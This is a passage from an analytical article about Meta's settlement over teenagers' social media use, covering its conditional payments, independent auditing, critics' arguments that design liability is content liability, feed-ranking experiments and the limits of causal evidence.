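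The agreement is also meant to change competitors' behaviour. About $5.3 billion of the money is payable only if YouTube and TikTok adopt comparable protections and make matching payments, which partly explains why reported totals range from $17 billion to $18 billion. Meta has committed to the daily limit and overnight block for five years, and will extend them to ten if the other two companies join. If they don't, teenagers who reach Meta's daily limit could spend a third hour on TikTok.

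An independent auditor will check compliance every year for the first five years. The analysis raises the questions of who will choose the auditor and what information the auditor will see. The measure also matters, as it did in Meta's settlement over housing adverts, which counted views instead of viewers. An auditor who checks only that the two-hour limit works would learn little about whether teenagers are better off.

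### Objections to liability for design

Some critics of Meta also oppose the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), by Mike Masnick, argues that suing over design is a way of suing over content. Masnick says nobody would get addicted to an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations if every video showed paint drying, so the harm must depend on what users post. Every search engine and forum has to decide how to order other people's content, if only by showing the newest first. If courts treat such decisions as product design, Masnick warns, Section 230 will protect almost nobody, and small sites will suffer along with large ones. The legal scholar Eric Goldman likewise calls the line between design and publishing "illusory".

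The paint-drying example shows that a feed needs appealing content to do harm, but the feed's design can matter too. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down people's feeds without deleting any, people felt warmer towards the other party. But this result also supports part of the free-speech objection. Ranking affects people by determining which posts they see, so a court that orders a different ranking also influences which speech reaches them. A limit on hours or notifications avoids most of this problem, which may be why the New Mexico judge could order one. Courts may therefore find it easier to restrict how long people use a feed than to change its objective.

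The evidence on causation is also limited. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's harm, not whether it was the only cause. The jurors were not unanimous, and California does not require them to be in civil cases. Their verdict cannot show how often social media harms teenagers, or how much of this woman's distress came from ranking rather than from beauty filters, notifications or the posts themselves. Researchers still dispute the wider effect on mental health. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching X's algorithm on or off did not change participants' well-being, but the experiment did not focus on teenagers who use social media heavily.

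Meta's research might help answer the question. The states alleged that the research linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and body-image concerns among young people. The Oakland trial had begun to make some of it public, but the settlement ended that process. Meta has promised to fund an independent research foundation, but the agreement's published outline does not specify how the foundation will stay independent of Meta.
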